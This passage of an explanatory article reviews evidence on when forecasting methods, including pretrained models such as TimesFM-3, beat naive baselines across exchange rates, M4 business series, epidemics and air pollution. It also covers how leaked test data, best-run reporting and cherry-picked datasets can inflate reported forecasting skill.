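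There is more agreement that forecasts improve at long horizons and when countries are pooled, as Engel, Mark and West also found in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, showed that a model of the dollar has fitted the data increasingly well since the early 1990s, which they attribute to better monetary policy. This is evidence about fit to past data, and Meese and Rogoff's point was that a good fit may not carry over to forecasts.

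Whether a method beats a simple baseline depends at least as much on how predictable the series is as on how sophisticated the method is. Exchange rates, like other market prices, are unusually hard to forecast. Hurricane paths are easier because they depend on winds that forecasters can measure, and official Atlantic track forecasts in 2025 had less than half the error of their baseline.

### Business and economic series

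Monthly sales, production and employment figures have trends and seasonal patterns that a method can learn. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast tens of thousands of such series, including 48,000 monthly ones. The organisers calculated each entry's symmetric percentage error and MASE, divided each by the same measure for a baseline called Naive2, and averaged the two ratios. Naive2 applies persistence to seasonally adjusted data, then restores the seasonal pattern.

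Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, rescored the ten best entries on 1,000 of the monthly series and added newer methods. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Score relative to Naive2 |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, a weighted combination of methods (second in M4) | 0.831 |
| Exponential smoothing with a neural network (M4 winner) | 0.848 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 0.860 |
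| TimesFM-3 (pretrained) | 0.862 |
| Average of three statistical methods | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta, a simple statistical method | 0.926 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.161 |

All 24 methods compared with Naive2 and seasonal naive beat both. The sample includes only M4's ten best entries, so it cannot show how many entrants lost to the baseline. Theta, a method from 2000, was 7% better than Naive2, and the best entry was 17% better. The choice between the two naive forecasts can change the verdict, since a method 5% worse than Naive2 would still be about 10% better than seasonal naive, the baseline in *fev-bench*.

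M4's results for machine learning are now out of date. Its winner was a hybrid whose neural network learned from many series at once. Since then, developers have built pretrained models, which learn from a huge collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, with 330 million parameters and a training collection of more than a trillion data points. Without being fitted to the M4 series, it scored about as well as the entries that came fifth to seventh. The top scores were close, and a statistical test of 22 methods found no significant difference between the best one and ten others, including TimesFM-3.

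The M4 data have been public for years, so a pretrained model may have been trained on them. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore also used 101 monthly series on the US economy and forecast January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The difference was not statistically significant, and seasonal naive was the only method that TimesFM-3 clearly beat. A few series raised TimesFM-3's mean MASE, such as short-term interest rates, where it extended the 2024 cuts much too far.

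### How much history a method needs

Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the M4 sample from shortened histories. Seasonal naive uses only the last 12 months, so its error stayed the same. The table shows how far each method's mean MASE was below seasonal naive's.

| Months of history | TimesFM-3 | Average of three statistical methods | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20% | 16% | 10% |
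| 48 | 26% | 27% | 22% |
| 96 | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| All (median 281) | 29% | 29% | 28% |

The pretrained model's advantage over the statistical methods was largest with two years of data and almost vanished with the full record. This makes sense because a model that has already learned from other series depends less on the history of the one it is forecasting. Pooling countries helped the exchange-rate models for the same reason.

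Their main experiment used invented data, which no model could have seen. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with histories of 24, 48, 96 or 200 steps, and forecast the next 12 steps. They fixed the processes, methods and tests before making any forecasts. For each combination of process and length, they compared the average MASE of six methods. Seasonal naive, which is ordinary persistence on the series without seasons, was the most accurate in 4 of the 36 combinations. Automatic ARIMA was the most accurate in 10 and TimesFM-3 in 16.

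One of the nine processes was exponential smoothing with a trend and a 12-step season. On series from this process with 24 steps of history, software that fits exponential smoothing models had a MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for seasonal naive. Two seasonal cycles were too few to estimate a seasonal model, so the software chose a model without seasons for every series. Seasonal naive copied last year's values and had nothing to estimate. A method can therefore include the correct model and still do much worse than a baseline if the history is short.

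TimesFM-3 was the safest method over 12 steps. Its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, compared with up to 2.22 times for automatic ARIMA and 5.65 times for seasonal naive. These figures depend on which processes the researchers chose. On seasonal series with at least four cycles of history, automatic ARIMA's errors were 21% to 24% smaller than TimesFM-3's when the seasonal pattern drifted. Seasonal naive also beat TimesFM-3 on those series at every length. The researchers gave seasonal naive the length of the season, which was an advantage, but when they gave TimesFM-3 the position in the season as an extra input, its error rose in seven of eight cases.

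TimesFM-3 was no longer a safe choice at longer horizons. One process grew and then levelled off at about 200, but TimesFM-3 forecast a fall from that plateau to 128 by step 48. Its MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, against 1.11 for persistence. Two other pretrained models made the same kind of mistake, and the researchers could not establish why.

### Epidemics

Infectious disease records are usually short and noisy, and forecasting results are correspondingly worse. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) tested 11 neural networks that use data from neighbouring regions, plus a linear network and an ARIMA model that do not, in *SpatialEpiBench*. The data were 11 records of COVID-19, influenza-like illness and deaths, nine daily and two weekly. They retrained every method from scratch every eight time steps on the latest 100 observations, and forecast up to four weeks ahead.

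Each method came closer to the outcome than the last observed value in fewer than half of its forecasts. This measure is slightly unfair to the methods, because where cases are rare, today's count and the later one are often both zero, and no forecast can be closer than a baseline that is exactly right. But almost all the methods also had a higher RMSE than the baseline.

Almost none of the methods beat the last value during outbreaks either, though they should have had their best chance then, because the last value always lags behind a rise. The methods forecast far too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. In one month-long outbreak in Missouri, several methods forecast only small increases, and others picked up the rise only near its end.

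Lyu and colleagues then added knowledge of epidemics to the methods, such as weekday reporting patterns and equations for how infections spread. Each addition made the forecasts worse more often than better. Choosing the best combination of additions for every method and dataset cut the RMSE by 9% on average, and some methods then beat the forecast that repeats the last value. These results are optimistic, because nobody would know the best combination in advance.

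The most successful attempt used an automated system that rewrote a model's code for 24 hours, guided by the model's errors on the influenza data. The resulting model beat the last-value forecast on 6 of the 11 datasets. The system tried more than 250 ways of using information from neighbouring regions, but none of the gain came from them, perhaps because adjacency is a poor guide to how infections spread.

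The neural networks may also have performed worse because they were trained on only 100 time steps, which is very little data for them. In the COVID-19 hub, where teams could use more information and clean their data, 17 of 26 models beat the flat line. *SpatialEpiBench* is therefore stronger evidence against these networks than against epidemic forecasting in general.

### The effect of the horizon

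A method that loses to a baseline at a short horizon can beat it at a longer one. On the weekly influenza data, every method lost to persistence (repeating the last value) one week ahead, but some slightly beat it at four weeks. Those wins may only reflect how quickly persistence gets worse as the horizon grows.

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) forecasts the daily level of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, at one station in Elche, Spain. Based on the RMSE, the seasonal ARIMA model had a skill against persistence of 0.03 one day ahead and 0.20 six days ahead. If days six apart have a correlation of only 0.2, climatology would have a skill of 0.21, about as good as the model's. The researchers did not test climatology, and they acknowledge that it may be a harder baseline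 to beat at longer horizons.

### One test year or many

García Crespi and colleagues studied whether the way a method is tested affects whether it beats the baseline. Their other method was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. When they trained it on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023, it beat persistence at every horizon from one to seven days, with a skill between 0.23 and 0.30.

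They then used rolling evaluation over 2020 to 2023 and retrained the model every month. Skill fell to −0.19 one day ahead, was close to zero at two to four days, and was between 0.07 and 0.14 at five to seven days. The seasonal ARIMA model beat XGBoost at every horizon in this test.

Despite its title, the paper does not quite show that rolling evaluation reversed a ranking, because the seasonal ARIMA model had no score on the single test year. The single-year and rolling tests also covered different years, and XGBoost had less training data at the start of the rolling test. The study averaged monthly skill scores, so a few months in which persistence did very well could have pulled the average down. That cannot explain the whole result, since XGBoost failed to beat persistence one day ahead in 34 of 47 months. XGBoost's good result in a single year was evidently a poor guide to how it would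 do in regular use.

### Leaks and flattering reports

Nearly all of the apparent skill in forecasts of daily share prices can come from a flawed test. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* compared 29 models with persistence at forecasting the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, and none beat it. Persistence had an RMSE of 53.16 index points, while the five linear models scored between 54.63 and 55.19. The other 24 models were neural network designs, each trained 30 times from different random starting points, and the best design averaged 53.97.

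Many published studies report large gains on this kind of problem, and the researchers identify three practices that could produce them. Some studies smooth the prices before scoring the forecasts, which can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. Smoothing typically blends each day's price with those around it, including later ones, so it can also leak information about the future. Other studies report only the best of many training runs, which can lower the RMSE by another 1 to 3 points. The third practice is to leave out the persistence baseline, so readers cannot compare the remaining error with it.

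The researchers estimate that these practices together could produce a reported RMSE of 34 when the correct figure is about 55. That would look like a 36% improvement on persistence, which had an RMSE of 53.16 on real prices. Even without smoothing, the best of 180 runs of the simplest recurrent networks had an RMSE of 52.99, just below persistence, although those networks averaged between 56 and 59.

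Pretrained models create a different risk of leaks, because their training data may include the test data. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit of 401 datasets used to test 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets were absent from every model's training data. An overlap of 0.1% could shift the percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

### Choosing the datasets

A researcher can also make a method look good by choosing which datasets to test it on. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024), Roque, Soares and colleagues ran 13 methods on 13 public datasets, ranked the methods by symmetric percentage error, and looked for the selection of datasets on which each one ranked best. They note that researchers usually test new methods on three to six datasets.

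| Datasets chosen | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

By choosing which three of 13 datasets to use, a researcher could place almost any of the 13 methods in the top three and make about half of them look best. There are 286 ways to choose three datasets and 715 ways to choose four, so even a mediocre method has many chances to look good. With six datasets, 10 of the methods could still reach the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three lowered the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%.

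The neural networks Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. By choosing which datasets to report, a researcher could have presented Informer as the best method on up to five datasets and TCN on six. Exponential smoothing had one of the two best median ranks over all the datasets, and its rank varied much less. Roque and colleagues also count accidental selection as cherry-picking. Someone who reads that a new method came first on four datasets should ask who chose those datasets and when.

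Small differences in setup can have a similar effect. Moretti, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared recent neural networks with much simpler ones on four popular datasets, giving all of them the same inputs. The simple networks often matched the recent ones, and removing a recent design's main new component could even improve its forecasts. Much of the reported progress came from other choices, such as whether a model used the same weights for every series. A new method may therefore beat an older one because of a better setup. A naive forecast is harder to set up badly, because its only setting is the season length.

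### Naive forecasts as permanent competitors

Live leaderboards avoid leaked test data by scoring forecasts of values that do not exist yet. One of them, TS-Arena, also includes four naive forecasts: the last value, the last season, the average of the most recent values, and the average of past seasons. Readers can therefore compare every pretrained model on it with simple baselines, and developers cannot leave those baselines out.

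A pretrained model can lose to seasonal naive even with normal settings and clean data. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, TimesFM-3 did so at every length on seasonal series with a drifting pattern. TS-Arena's *Statistical Baselines* is therefore too strict in saying that such a loss almost certainly means the model has the wrong settings for the series or a problem with its data. On a random walk, even a perfectly configured model can at best tie with the last-value forecast on average.
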